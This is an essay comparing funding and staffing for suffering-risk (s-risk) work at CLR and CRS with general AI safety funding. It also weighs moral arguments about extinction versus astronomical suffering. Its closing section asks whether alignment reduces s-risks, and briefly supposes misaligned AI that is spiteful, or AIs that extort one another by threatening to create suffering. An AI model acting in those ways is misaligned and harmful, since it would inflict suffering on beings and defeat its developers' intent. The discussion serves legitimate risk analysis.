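The finances of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) looked much worse at the end of 2022. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) reported that CLR had cut its 2023 budget by 30% and that staff had taken voluntary pay cuts, which extended its reserves to six months. CLR wanted at least $750,000 more to extend them to nine months. It blamed "recent events", probably the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes.

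The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) made much of the cut in its budget for gross salaries, which fell from £1,068,070 in *CLR Budget 2022* (2022) to £718,366 in *CLR Budget 2023* (2023). But CLR received £3.03 million in donations and grants in 2023, compared with the £2.06 million it had budgeted for, and ended the year with a surplus of just over £1 million. Income fell again in 2024, by 24%, and CLR ran a deficit of £45,397.

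The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still depends on a few large donors, and about 92% of its donated income in 2024 came as grants. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), by contrast, gets all its money from individual donors. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) sets a target of $200,000 for 2026, which would support the equivalent of three full-time staff. Half that amount would be enough to keep CRS's key people.

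### Grants, and how to avoid counting them twice

The CLR Fund supports individuals outside CLR. In 2024 it made three grants totalling £128,874, including one for living expenses during an independent project on bargaining between AIs. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, paid four more grants totalling £9,724 on CLR's recommendation. CLR's spending already includes the CLR Fund's grants, so only the £9,724 should be added to it.

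CLR budgeted £150,000 for its fund's grants in both 2022 and 2023, but the fund spent only £31,533 in 2023. Not every grant goes to research that is obviously about s-risks. The ten recipients in 2022 included one person studying the suffering of wild animals and another asking whether moral uncertainty should lead people to prioritise s-risks. They also included someone taking a conversion course in computer science and someone studying why neural networks favour simple solutions.

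The table leaves out grants to CLR from Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) because that money appears in CLR's spending when CLR uses it. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit called Polaris Ventures until early 2025, has also taken CLR's advice on grants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* lists a 2025 grant of $200,000 from SFF, with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longterm Wiki is an aggregator, so its listing is weaker evidence than audited accounts.

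| Year | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £1.72m | CLR's actual spending, including grants | Charity Commission |
| 2023 | £2.01m | CLR's actual spending, including £0.03m of grants and £0.29m of depreciation | Charity Commission; Center on Long-Term Risk |
| 2024 | £2.36m | CLR's actual spending, including £0.14m of grants and £0.28m of depreciation | Center on Long-Term Risk |
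| 2025 | £1.50m | CLR's planned spending, without the CLR Fund or depreciation | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| 2026 | $0.40m | CLR's fundraising target, which is only part of its budget | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| 2026 | $0.20m | CRS's fundraising target | Center for Reducing Suffering |

### What AI safety as a whole receives

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

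Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation's total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, so the growth in AI safety funding did not come from shrinking everything else. More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, its longtime main funder. Total giving that year was around $1 billion, of which AI safety made up roughly a third.

Other funders' figures are less certain. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) calls many of its numbers best guesses and warns that the same money may appear under more than one funder. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The bulletin estimates Longview's 2026 total from a running count on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase gives $354 million,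 which assumes the second half of the year matches the first.

Totals reported by recipients can't simply be added to the funders' totals. FAR.AI, a research organisation, announced its 2025 funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient and SFF, so most or all of that money could already be counted in the funders' rows. The announcement still gives a sense of scale, because FAR.AI secured commitments worth more than ten times what CLR and CRS spend in a year, though it may spend them over several years.

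| Year | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351m | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1bn | The same, as expected for the full year | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | Over $60m | Money directed by Longview, which may overlap with other rows | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
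| 2026 | $20–40m | SFF's planned giving | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| 2026 | $100m | Macroscopic's planned giving to all causes | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| 2025 | Over $30m | Commitments received by FAR.AI, which overlap with the funders' rows | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million* |

The table leaves out government institutes and the safety teams inside AI companies. Including them would make the general field larger still.

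The money is harder to divide by approach. Coefficient's totals combine technical research, such as alignment and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), with computer security and training for new people. The archive on the 80,000 Hours website gives a rough idea of how much attention each topic gets. It has 29 items on power-seeking AI, 18 on the moral status of digital minds, 17 on AI-enabled power grabs, 13 on catastrophic misuse and 11 on s-risks. Items can belong to several topics, and the s-risk total includes an interview about digital minds. These counts reflect one organisation's editorial choices, but they are far less lopsided than the money, with more than a third as many items on s-risks as on power-seeking AI.

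### The narrow count

Comparing the two sides requires converting pounds to dollars. CRS equates $200,000 with about £150,000 in its appeal, which implies a rate of $1.33 to the pound.

CLR planned to spend $1.99 million in 2025. The CLR Fund adds $0.18 million if it gave as much as in 2024, and CRS adds $0.20 million if its 2026 target is a fair guide to its 2025 spending. The total is about $2.4 million. The 2024 figure below uses CLR's actual spending without depreciation, and the 2026 figure assumes that CLR raises its $400,000 and spends all of it on top of the 2025 level.

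| Year | Targeted s-risk work | Coefficient's AI safety commitments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.0m | $168m | 57 to 1 |
| 2025 | $2.4m | $351m | 148 to 1 |
| 2026 | $2.8m | Over $1bn | Over 360 to 1 |

The assumptions about CRS and the CLR Fund barely affect the ratio, which would be 161 to 1 if CRS had spent nothing in 2025. A bigger problem is that Coefficient reports commitments, while CLR reports spending. Coefficient counts a three-year grant in full in the year it commits the money, so in a period of rapid growth the ratio overstates the difference in current spending. Leaving out every other AI safety funder understates the difference. The ratios are accurate to within perhaps a factor of two, and the gap is much larger than that.

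The gap is widening more from growth in general AI safety than from decline in s-risk work. Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026 are at least six times its 2024 commitments, while CLR's staff costs stayed roughly level from 2024 to 2025. One percent of Coefficient's expected 2026 commitments would be $10 million, more than three times the whole narrow count.

### The broad count

A broader count adds work on digital minds and on cooperative AI, which aims to help AI systems cooperate with each other and with people. There is a reasonable case for including both. 80,000 Hours lists cooperative AI among the kinds of AI work most relevant to s-risks, and CLR says it helped to build that field. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded some of CLR's research on spiteful AI, so the same project can count as both s-risk research and cooperative AI work.

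Macroscopic matters most here because it plans to give $100 million in 2026, about 36 times the narrow count. That sum covers all causes, and the share that belongs in the broad count is unknown. The table shows how the 2026 ratio changes with that share.

| Share of Macroscopic's giving counted | Broad total | Ratio to Coefficient's $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.8m | 360 to 1 |
| 10% | $12.8m | 78 to 1 |
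| 25% | $27.8m | 36 to 1 |
| 50% | $52.8m | 19 to 1 |
| All | $102.8m | 10 to 1 |

The totals double count whatever Macroscopic gives CLR, and they leave out other funders' grants for cooperative AI and digital minds. The last row is unrealistic because it assumes that every Macroscopic grant goes to s-risks, cooperative AI or digital minds. But counting even a modest share of those grants changes the ratio a great deal. Estimates that s-risks receive a few tenths of a percent of AI safety funding and that they receive several percent could both be correct, depending on which work counts as s-risk work.

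The narrow count is a better measure of how much work is motivated by concern about s-risks, while the broad count is a better measure of how much work might reduce them. But the broad count has no obvious boundary. If it includes cooperative AI because that would help, it might also have to include some research on power concentration, or even some ordinary alignment work.

### How many people?

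80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. It estimates in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. Together, these estimates imply that at least 20 times as many people work on alignment and control as on s-risks.

The two figures come from different years. The s-risk profile dates from September 2022, while the career guide discusses an incident from July 2025, so it must be more recent. If the number of s-risk researchers had changed a lot since 2022, the ratio would mean little. CLR's staff numbers don't suggest much change: it had 15 employees in 2022, 13 in 2023 and 17 in 2024, according to the Open Charities website, which republishes charity records. Adding the three full-time posts that CRS hopes to fund gives about 20 people, some of them in operations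 rather than research. On that count, the ratio is 50 to 1.

Either way, the gap in people is smaller than the gap in money. One reason may be that s-risk work is cheap. In 2024, CLR's staff costs averaged about £50,000 per employee, and its median budget allowed only about £100,000 for computing. The count of 1,000 also leaves out people working on AI governance, fieldbuilding and security, some of whom Coefficient funds.

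S-risks aren't unique in having so few people. 80,000 Hours puts the number working on many other risks in the tens as well.

The supply of new people is also small. In 2022, CLR spoke with more than 150 potential contributors and thought that perhaps five to ten could become really valuable members of its community. In 2024, 23 people took its introductory course and 10 joined its summer research fellowship. The 2025 fellowship drew a record number of applications, but CLR took only four fellows so that each would have good supervision.

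Some of CLR's former summer fellows have gone to general AI safety and longtermist organisations such as Redwood Research and Longview, and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left CLR for OpenAI in 2022. CLR cites the fellowship's record as a reason to donate, and it may well be one, but these moves also mean that part of the money in the narrow count trains people for the rest of the field. Departures also hurt a small organisation more than a large one. CLR's executive director stepped down in January 2025 and its research director left that August, and the loss of staff forced it to cut back on community building.

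### What would people in the field change?

Before a February 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk, the organisers asked attendees whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks "on the current margin". Attendees answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and 59 people agreed to make their answers public.

Respondents most wanted to expand work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. It scored +0.78 on average, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more of it. "Better futures" work, which aims to improve the long-term future beyond ensuring that humanity survives, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, the traditional centre of the field, scored −0.14. That slight preference for less came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

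The headline findings don't include a result for s-risks. The closest result is on human takeover, which is relevant because a cruel or fanatical ruler with an obedient AI is one of the main ways an s-risk could happen. But someone can want to prevent dictatorship without thinking about astronomical suffering, so this result is only indirect evidence of interest in s-risks.

It is also unclear what the scores mean for the division of money. Some respondents may have assumed a growing budget and voted for more spending on nearly everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another. The attendees were a small, selected group, and several widely read papers that circulated before the summit argued for more work on human takeover. The organisers replied that attendees' own votes had pushed those papers up the reading list and that many people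 probably answered before reading them.

80,000 Hours rates s-risks "sometimes recommended", which means that work on them could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future but offers fewer promising opportunities than its top problems. Its 2025 *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* placed s-risks among its "emerging priorities", alongside the moral status of digital minds. 80,000 Hours considers these problems more speculative for now but thinks they could become critical as AI develops. The same revision placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the main list. Because 80,000 Hours advises people on careers, its ranking probably influences how many people work on each problem as well as reflecting it.

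### How the split arose

The general field started first, and *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces it to two organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AGI, and it turned to the dangers in 2005. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study existential risks. Members of the two organisations wrote most of the early influential work on AI risk and saw the main problem as the technical one of aligning AGI with human values. Effective altruism got its name in 2011 and brought donors and career advice to a field already centred on alignment.

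The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses. It spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* (2026). AI safety as a whole was still small then, and one early estimate put its total spending in 2017 at about $9 million. Coefficient alone committed almost 40 times that amount in 2025.

S-risk work developed within a separate group of Swiss and German-speaking effective altruists. CLR was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation until the end of 2021, when it became an independent charity in London. The foundation began closing down in 2024 and passed donations on to CLR. CRS started in 2020 and has close ties to CLR. CLR's five trustees in 2024 included Baumann, who co-founded CRS, and Daniel, who introduced s-risks to the EA conference in 2017.

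Some donors fund both s-risk work and other AI safety work. CLR names Coefficient and SFF among its institutional funders, along with Macroscopic and Community Foundation Ireland. Coefficient, the largest AI safety funder in this account, has therefore supported s-risk work, but CLR's whole budget is less than 1% of what Coefficient now commits to AI safety. Most longtermists believe that preventing extinction should come first, which helps explain the gap.

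The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has also moved closer to the general field of AI safety. In 2022 it described its goal as reducing "the worst risks of astronomical suffering". It now describes its goal as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI, although reducing suffering remains its main ethical focus. For 2026 it planned more joint work with other AI safety researchers on the character traits that language models develop.

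## Why do most longtermists put preventing extinction first?

Longtermists who put preventing extinction first usually argue that the future will probably be good if humanity survives, and that extinction would prevent that future. They also argue that advanced AI is much more likely to cause extinction than to cause an s-risk, and that people know more about how to prevent extinction than how to prevent s-risks. All four claims are open to doubt, and how much the doubts matter depends on how a person weighs suffering against happiness.

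### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity's descendants settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it has about 10¹³ stars. If each star can support 10 billion people, there is room for 10²³ people at once. Computers could simulate many more minds. Bostrom assumed that each star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷, which allows about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century. Even on the biological estimate, delaying settlement by one second loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

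Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could probably change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the settled period would last a billion years, raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. A utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should therefore concentrate on reducing existential risk. The forum reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers usually use the phrase for the value lost through failed or flawed expansion, not through delay.

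The argument doesn't by itself rank extinction above s-risks, because Bostrom's existential risks include futures in which people survive but things go irreversibly wrong. It also assumes the extra lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because people commonly think most lives today are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could probably provide at least minimally good conditions.

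### Would the future be good?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine that assumption in detail in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They first extrapolate from the present and get no clear answer. Most people seem fairly content, but 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living. There are also between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human, and many of them die young and painfully.

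Whether settling space is good depends a lot on how much small animals count. In one model, it is good if an animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. For an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons, taking the square root raises its weight from a millionth of a human's to a thousandth. Changing other assumptions can also reverse the answer.

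Their main argument for optimism is that future agents will probably value some things that people value today, or things that people today don't care about either way, but are very unlikely to value exactly what people today consider bad. If these agents can shape the world to their preferences, some futures will be designed to be good and hardly any to be bad. Lukas Gloor, who writes from a more suffering-focused perspective, agrees that, at the extremes, a civilisation would try to bring about a very good outcome, but a very bad one requires things to go wrong in specific ways.

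But Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that people can also cause a great deal of suffering as a by-product, as they do on factory farms. DiGiovanni points out that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong.

Gloor also thinks that something close to a galaxy-wide paradise is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which settling space produces much less happiness. His own intuition was closer to 100 times, but he lowered the figure because other people are more optimistic. He bases the estimate on his judgement that destructive competition is hard to overcome. Many of these lesser futures could still contain far more happiness than suffering, and he considers futures of almost unrelieved misery very rare too.

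### What would extinction forfeit?

Some people hold a person-affecting view, on which moral obligations are mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create happy lives isn't a loss. Bostrom calculated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, which he put in the same broad range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, extinction would be astronomically bad only if people alive now might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe. Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1%. But people who hold the person-affecting view would also have a reason to hurry, because many of those now alive might otherwise die of old age first.

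Surviving this century also doesn't guarantee a long future. Suppose every century carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average, and eliminating this century's risk would raise that to five. If the risk were 1% per century, eliminating this century's risk would raise the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases. It becomes astronomical only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there, which some longtermists expect once humanity gets through a present "time of perils".

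*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* sketches a future containing between 1 and 10⁴⁰ lives, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The top order of magnitude has only a fortieth of the probability but about 90% of the expected lives. Preventing an early extinction is therefore astronomically valuable only if it makes that top range more likely, rather than just helping humanity survive somewhat longer. The usual reply is that even a small chance of reaching the top range leaves the expected gain very large. Both points also apply to s-risks, since a civilisation that soon dies out can't sustain suffering for billions of years.

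Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that if humanity went extinct, another species from Earth, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI could settle space instead, and that any of these might do worse than humanity's descendants. This gives even people who focus on suffering some reason to want humanity to survive. Nuclear war and pandemics may also be more likely to delay space settlement than to prevent it. Gloor put the chance of only a delay at roughly 80–93%, but he mostly deferred to people who had studied how civilisation might recover.

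### How much likelier is extinction?

80,000 Hours guesses that futures worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, but it gives no number. It suggests that there may be strong incentives to prevent such futures, and that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. It also lists reasons for concern, including the growing power of technology to create suffering if anybody wants to use it that way, and says the likelihood is hard to know because so few people study the question.

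The other judgements are no better grounded. When a reader asked Gloor whether anybody had assigned even rough probabilities to his s-risk scenarios, he said nobody had done so in a principled way. Another forum writer guessed that an s-risk is a tenth as likely as an AI transition with several competing powers, and called the guess wild. Metaculus forecast a 74% chance of such a multipolar outcome, so the guess would make an s-risk 7.4% likely. A reader replied that a tenth sounded high, partly because threats of torture have no effect on an AI that cares only about paperclips.

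It is only slightly reassuring that nothing this bad has happened yet. Deaths from wars, famines and epidemics may follow a power law, in which a few events cause most of the harm. If s-risks follow the same pattern, a long period without an extreme case is weak evidence that one is unlikely.

80,000 Hours is probably right that s-risks are less likely than extinction, at least if we count only futures worse than extinction. Such a future needs a civilisation or an AI that survives, expands and creates enough suffering to outweigh any happiness alongside it, while extinction requires much less. But a "much lower" probability could be ten times lower or a million times lower, and the case for s-risk work is far stronger if it is only ten times lower.

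### Do people know better how to prevent it?

80,000 Hours says that current work on s-risks is mostly research and encouraging others to join the field, because so little about these risks is certain. It advises people to understand the subject well before trying to achieve anything more substantive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, by contrast, think that efforts to prevent extinction are unusually effective and urgent.

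This argument is more convincing for extinction in general than for extinction caused by AI. People know how to track asteroids and stockpile vaccines, but nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI reliably do what its developers intend. Extinction risks and s-risks are also harder to compare where the same alignment work could reduce both. And s-risks are presumably poorly understood partly because so few people have studied them.

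### A worked comparison

The four claims combine in a simple calculation. The benefit of reducing a risk is the reduction in its probability multiplied by the loss from the outcome. The loss is the difference in value between that outcome and the future that would happen if it were avoided.

Suppose that the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of an s-risk is 0.1%. These numbers are only illustrative. Cutting each risk by a hundredth of itself reduces extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points and the s-risk by 0.001. The two achievements are worth the same if the s-risk loss is 100 times the extinction loss. Other probabilities give other break-even points:

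| Chance of extinction | Chance of an s-risk | S-risk loss needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10 times the extinction loss |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 times |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 50% | 0.1% | 500 times |

The break-even point also depends on cost. In the second row, it falls from 100 to 20 if the same money would remove 5% of the s-risk but only 1% of the extinction risk.

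Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, a universe full of happiness is worth 1, and a universe equally full of equally intense suffering is worth −*k*, where *k* is again the exchange rate between suffering and happiness. If the future would otherwise be worth *v*, extinction loses *v* and the s-risk loses *v* + *k*. The table shows how many times larger the s-risk loss is.

| Value of the replacement future (*v*) | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
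|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 21 | 201 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

Someone who expects a wholly happy future needs an exchange rate of 99 to reach the 100-fold difference, while someone who expects a future worth a tenth as much needs only 9.9. People who give suffering more weight will usually also think less of any future that contains some. If the replacement future is worth nothing or less, extinction isn't a loss.

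The losses in the table are for an s-risk that fills the universe with misery. If only 1% of the population suffered and everyone else flourished, the loss would be a hundredth as large. With a wholly happy replacement future, *k* would have to be 9,999 to make the s-risk loss 100 times the extinction loss. The s-risks that seem most likely, such as an underclass within a prosperous civilisation, may therefore involve much smaller losses than those that seem least likely.

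### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Gloor sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice. Upside-focused views, unlike downside-focused ones, prioritize securing very good outcomes. The two kinds of view differ in how they compare four possible futures: a world that stays as it is today, a small paradise on Earth, a paradise across many galaxies and a galaxy-wide dystopia. On a downside-focused view, the biggest difference is between the dystopia and the other three, while on an upside-focused view it is between the galactic paradise and the other three. On an upside-focused view, even the small paradise may seem a poor use of the universe.

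A person's theory of value doesn't settle whether they are upside-focused or downside-focused. Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight, and Gloor considers them upside-focused because he thinks there is more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If they had good reason to expect a terrible future, they would become downside-focused without changing their values. Gloor estimates that a view is clearly downside-focused if it treats preventing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. His lower figure is close to the 99 in the worked comparison, although his is a judgement.

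Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. At one extreme, absolute negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. Lexical versions also count happiness, but hold that no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, or any suffering beyond some threshold. Weak versions hold that it takes more than an equal amount of happiness to outweigh suffering. One reader objected that grouping these views is unhelpful, since a weak negative utilitarian agrees far more with a classical utilitarian than with someone who counts only suffering. Gloor replied that, for decisions about the long-term future, different theories still tend to lead to one of two sets of priorities.

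DiGiovanni defends the stronger suffering-focused views with the Very Repugnant Conclusion. One world contains only very happy people. Another contains even more people in pure agony, plus a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If happiness and suffering simply add up, the second world is better as long as its vast population is large enough. An exchange rate that gives suffering more weight doesn't avoid this, because multiplying the number of barely worthwhile lives by the same factor restores the result. Critics answer that people can't grasp such large numbers, so their intuitions undervalue the mild happiness. DiGiovanni responds that evolution biased people in the other direction, since a species that thought life wasn't worth its suffering would not have lasted.

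People can care about s-risks without settling this dispute. At *k* = 1, an s-risk that fills the universe still loses at least twice as much value as extinction. A classical utilitarian should therefore prefer to work on it if the same effort would reduce its probability by more than half as many percentage points as it would reduce the probability of extinction. On almost every moral view, it is also better to remove the misery from an otherwise flourishing future, as long as the flourishing remains.

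Downside-focused views make it harder to justify work on some extinction risks, because survival makes large-scale suffering possible. Gloor and DiGiovanni firmly reject the idea that anyone should therefore increase extinction risk. They argue that doing so would betray people with other values and discredit efforts to reduce suffering, and DiGiovanni adds that it could cause catastrophes short of extinction. Gloor recommends cooperating with people who hold other values on shared aims.

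### Is suffering simpler than value?

The worked comparison assumed that a universe can hold as much suffering as happiness. In *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, Chi (2024) doubts this. Many people think the best lives need a mixture of goods such as friendship, meaning, love and beauty, whereas extreme pain is simple and extremely bad. If complex experiences take more computation, the same amount of energy could produce more suffering than value.

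Gloor gives an example in a comment on the post. Many people would want the other minds in their utopia to be real, with their own memories and choices, which limits how densely anyone could pack it. A dystopia can be repetitive and isolated, and its other characters can be fake, yet it would be just as terrible. Suppose this lets misery be packed ten times as densely as a worthwhile utopia. If the replacement future is wholly good, the exchange rate needed for a 100-fold difference then falls from 99 to 9.9.

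Another commenter objected that every complex good has an equally complex opposite, such as hostility for friendship. That is true, but the argument only needs one kind of extreme badness to be simple. The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that simple pleasure can be as good as simple pain is bad, or that the worst suffering is complex. Nobody has measured how much computation either kind of experience needs, so the factor of ten is just an illustration.

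DiGiovanni uses the same idea to question whether the average future would be good. If a valuable future needs many things to go right together and a bad one needs only a few to go wrong, the average future is worth less than it first appears. That would lower *v* in the second table and make the s-risk loss larger by comparison.

### Risk aversion

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) disputes the assumption that people must maximise expected value. It seems reasonable to prefer a certain 30 units to a 50% chance of 100, even though the gamble is worth 50 on average. A risk-averse rule permits this by giving extra weight to worse outcomes. One such rule squares the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, so the gamble scores 0.25 × 100 = 25, less than the certain 30.

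Pettigrew's model includes a long happy future, in which 10 billion people live wonderful lives for a billion years. He assigns it a value of 10¹⁹ and a probability of one in 100,000, and assigns an equally long miserable future a value of −10¹⁹ and a probability of one in ten million. The chance of extinction in the next century is 1%, and most of the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future. All these figures are assumptions rather than estimates. A donation that reduces extinction risk by one in 100,000 makes the other futures proportionally more likely, which adds the equivalent of about a billion wonderful years of life in expectation.

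Under the squaring rule, the weight of the happy future falls to one in ten billion, while the weight of the miserable one roughly doubles to two in ten million. Misery then counts about 2,000 times as much as happiness, instead of a hundredth as much, so preventing extinction does harm overall.

Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this as a reason to reject the ethical assumptions behind it, and he takes no side. The abstract of another version of *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* claims only that risk-averse theories do not always recommend longtermist interventions. It is unclear why risk aversion should govern moral choices. Pettigrew suggests that people could apply their own attitude to risk or the combined attitude of everyone affected, but someone who maximises expected value could reject both options.

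Even if the argument works, it supports s-risk work more strongly than hastening extinction. In the model, bringing about extinction slightly sooner reduces the chance of the miserable future by about one part in 100,000. A charity that reduced that chance by one part in 1,000 by improving the future would do about 100 times as much to avoid misery, without giving up any happiness. Pettigrew's three options don't include such a charity, and the model can't show whether one could succeed.

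### Uncertainty about values

Many people aren't sure what exchange rate to use. Chi argues that their uncertainty is lopsided, because many think the best happiness and the worst suffering are equally important, some suspect suffering matters more, and very few suspect the opposite. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* disputed "very few", citing a survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. About 10% of respondents preferred a gamble with less than a 50% chance of heaven, and hell otherwise, to certain oblivion. But another reader noted that 6% chose certain hell over oblivion, so some answers may reflect confusion or a belief that existence is valuable in itself.

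Averaging over exchange rates gives different answers depending on which unit is fixed. Suppose someone is 90% confident that *k* is 1 and 10% confident that it is 1,000. If happiness has a fixed value of 1, the average badness of suffering is about 101, which is enough to favour s-risk work in the main example. If suffering has a fixed badness of 1 instead, the average value of happiness is about 0.9, so the effective exchange rate is only 1.1. The person's beliefs are the same in both calculations and don't determine which unit to use.

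One alternative is a "moral parliament", in which each view gets seats in proportion to its credibility and the members bargain over what to do. This would probably split resources between the sides instead of giving everything to one. Chi also points out that people disagree more about what is good than about what is bad. A compromise might therefore favour reducing suffering, which almost everyone wants.

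People who are uncertain might instead try to preserve humanity and let wiser descendants decide. If the descendants concluded that suffering matters most, they could choose not to settle space, or to settle it very carefully. Gloor thinks this argument from option value is much weaker than its supporters claim, because thoughtful and compassionate descendants would already avoid most of the worst futures, and the main danger is that such people never gain control. He accepts that option value still counts for something, since later generations could discover new moral or scientific considerations. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also conclude that the option value is small, despite favouring work on extinction risk overall.

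Chi was arguing only against people who dismiss s-risks because they assume good and bad are symmetrical, and doesn't claim that this settles priorities. Chi agreed with a commenter that we can infer little from the best and worst possible experiences about how much happiness and suffering to expect.

### Social explanations

People might also neglect s-risks for reasons unrelated to their importance. Forum writers have suggested that extreme suffering is too upsetting to think about, that technology founders prefer to fund exciting projects, and that people fear being associated with those who would welcome human extinction. Another suggestion is that extinction feels more pressing because it could kill people alive today, while the worst s-risks would probably affect beings who don't exist yet.

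The evidence for these explanations is thin. No survey in this literature shows that people accept the case for s-risk work but avoid it because it is distressing, and the daily work is often game theory and writing papers. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have both supported CLR, which counts against the idea that major donors refuse to fund the subject, though they may still give less than they otherwise would. Some indirect evidence suggests worry about association. Writers who defend downside-focused views often warn readers not to increase extinction risk, and DiGiovanni explicitly mentions the damage to the cause. These warnings show that the writers take the problem seriously, but they don't show that it has driven donors or researchers away.

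A shortage of places is easier to document. CLR's 2025 summer fellowship had more applicants than places, so at least some people who wanted to enter the field couldn't do so that way. 80,000 Hours also cites its guess about probabilities as one of its reasons for focusing on extinction, which is direct evidence that the arguments themselves affect priorities.

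## Does AI alignment work also reduce suffering risks?

Better alignment makes some pathways to astronomical suffering less likely and others more likely, and nobody has shown which effect is larger. If ordinary alignment work already lowers s-risks enough overall, a small budget for targeted s-risk work could be reasonable, because a far larger field would be doing much of the same work.

### Pathway by pathway

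Better alignment most clearly helps against spiteful AI. If an AI wants to cause harm and its developers didn't intend it to, it is misaligned. The proposed remedies are ordinary alignment research aimed at this problem, including interpretability and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour during training to correct it.

Alignment should also make it less likely that an indifferent AI fills space with suffering workers or simulations. Gloor expects that an AI with some concern for suffering would give up some efficiency to avoid causing it. It might run fewer or less detailed simulations, or build robots that work slightly less well but are happy most of the time. DiGiovanni adds that solving alignment would make people better able to think about how to settle space without causing suffering as a by-product.

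These benefits depend on whose values the AI adopts. jonleighton and david-veldran warn that aligning AI with present values could preserve or even lock in society's moral blind spots. Gloor thinks an aligned AI is more likely than one with random goals to create minds whose suffering nobody notices. An AI that serves humans might simulate a wilderness for its beauty or create characters for virtual reality games, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to do either. Wild animals are also probably more likely to spread to other planets if humans stay in control, since few other agents would value wildlife for its own sake.

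Alignment increases the danger from cruel or fanatical people. A dictator may lose power to a misaligned AI, but not to a reliably obedient one. An AI that refused cruel orders from anyone would be safer, but only as long as nobody could retrain it.

Alignment could either reduce or worsen conflict between AIs. Gloor worries about AIs with "little to lose". To a paperclip maximiser, a human utopia is about as bad as an empty universe, so it may bargain recklessly. Alignment would make such AIs rarer. But the danger of extortion may be greatest when only some powerful AIs are aligned, because the others could threaten to cause suffering that the aligned ones want to prevent.

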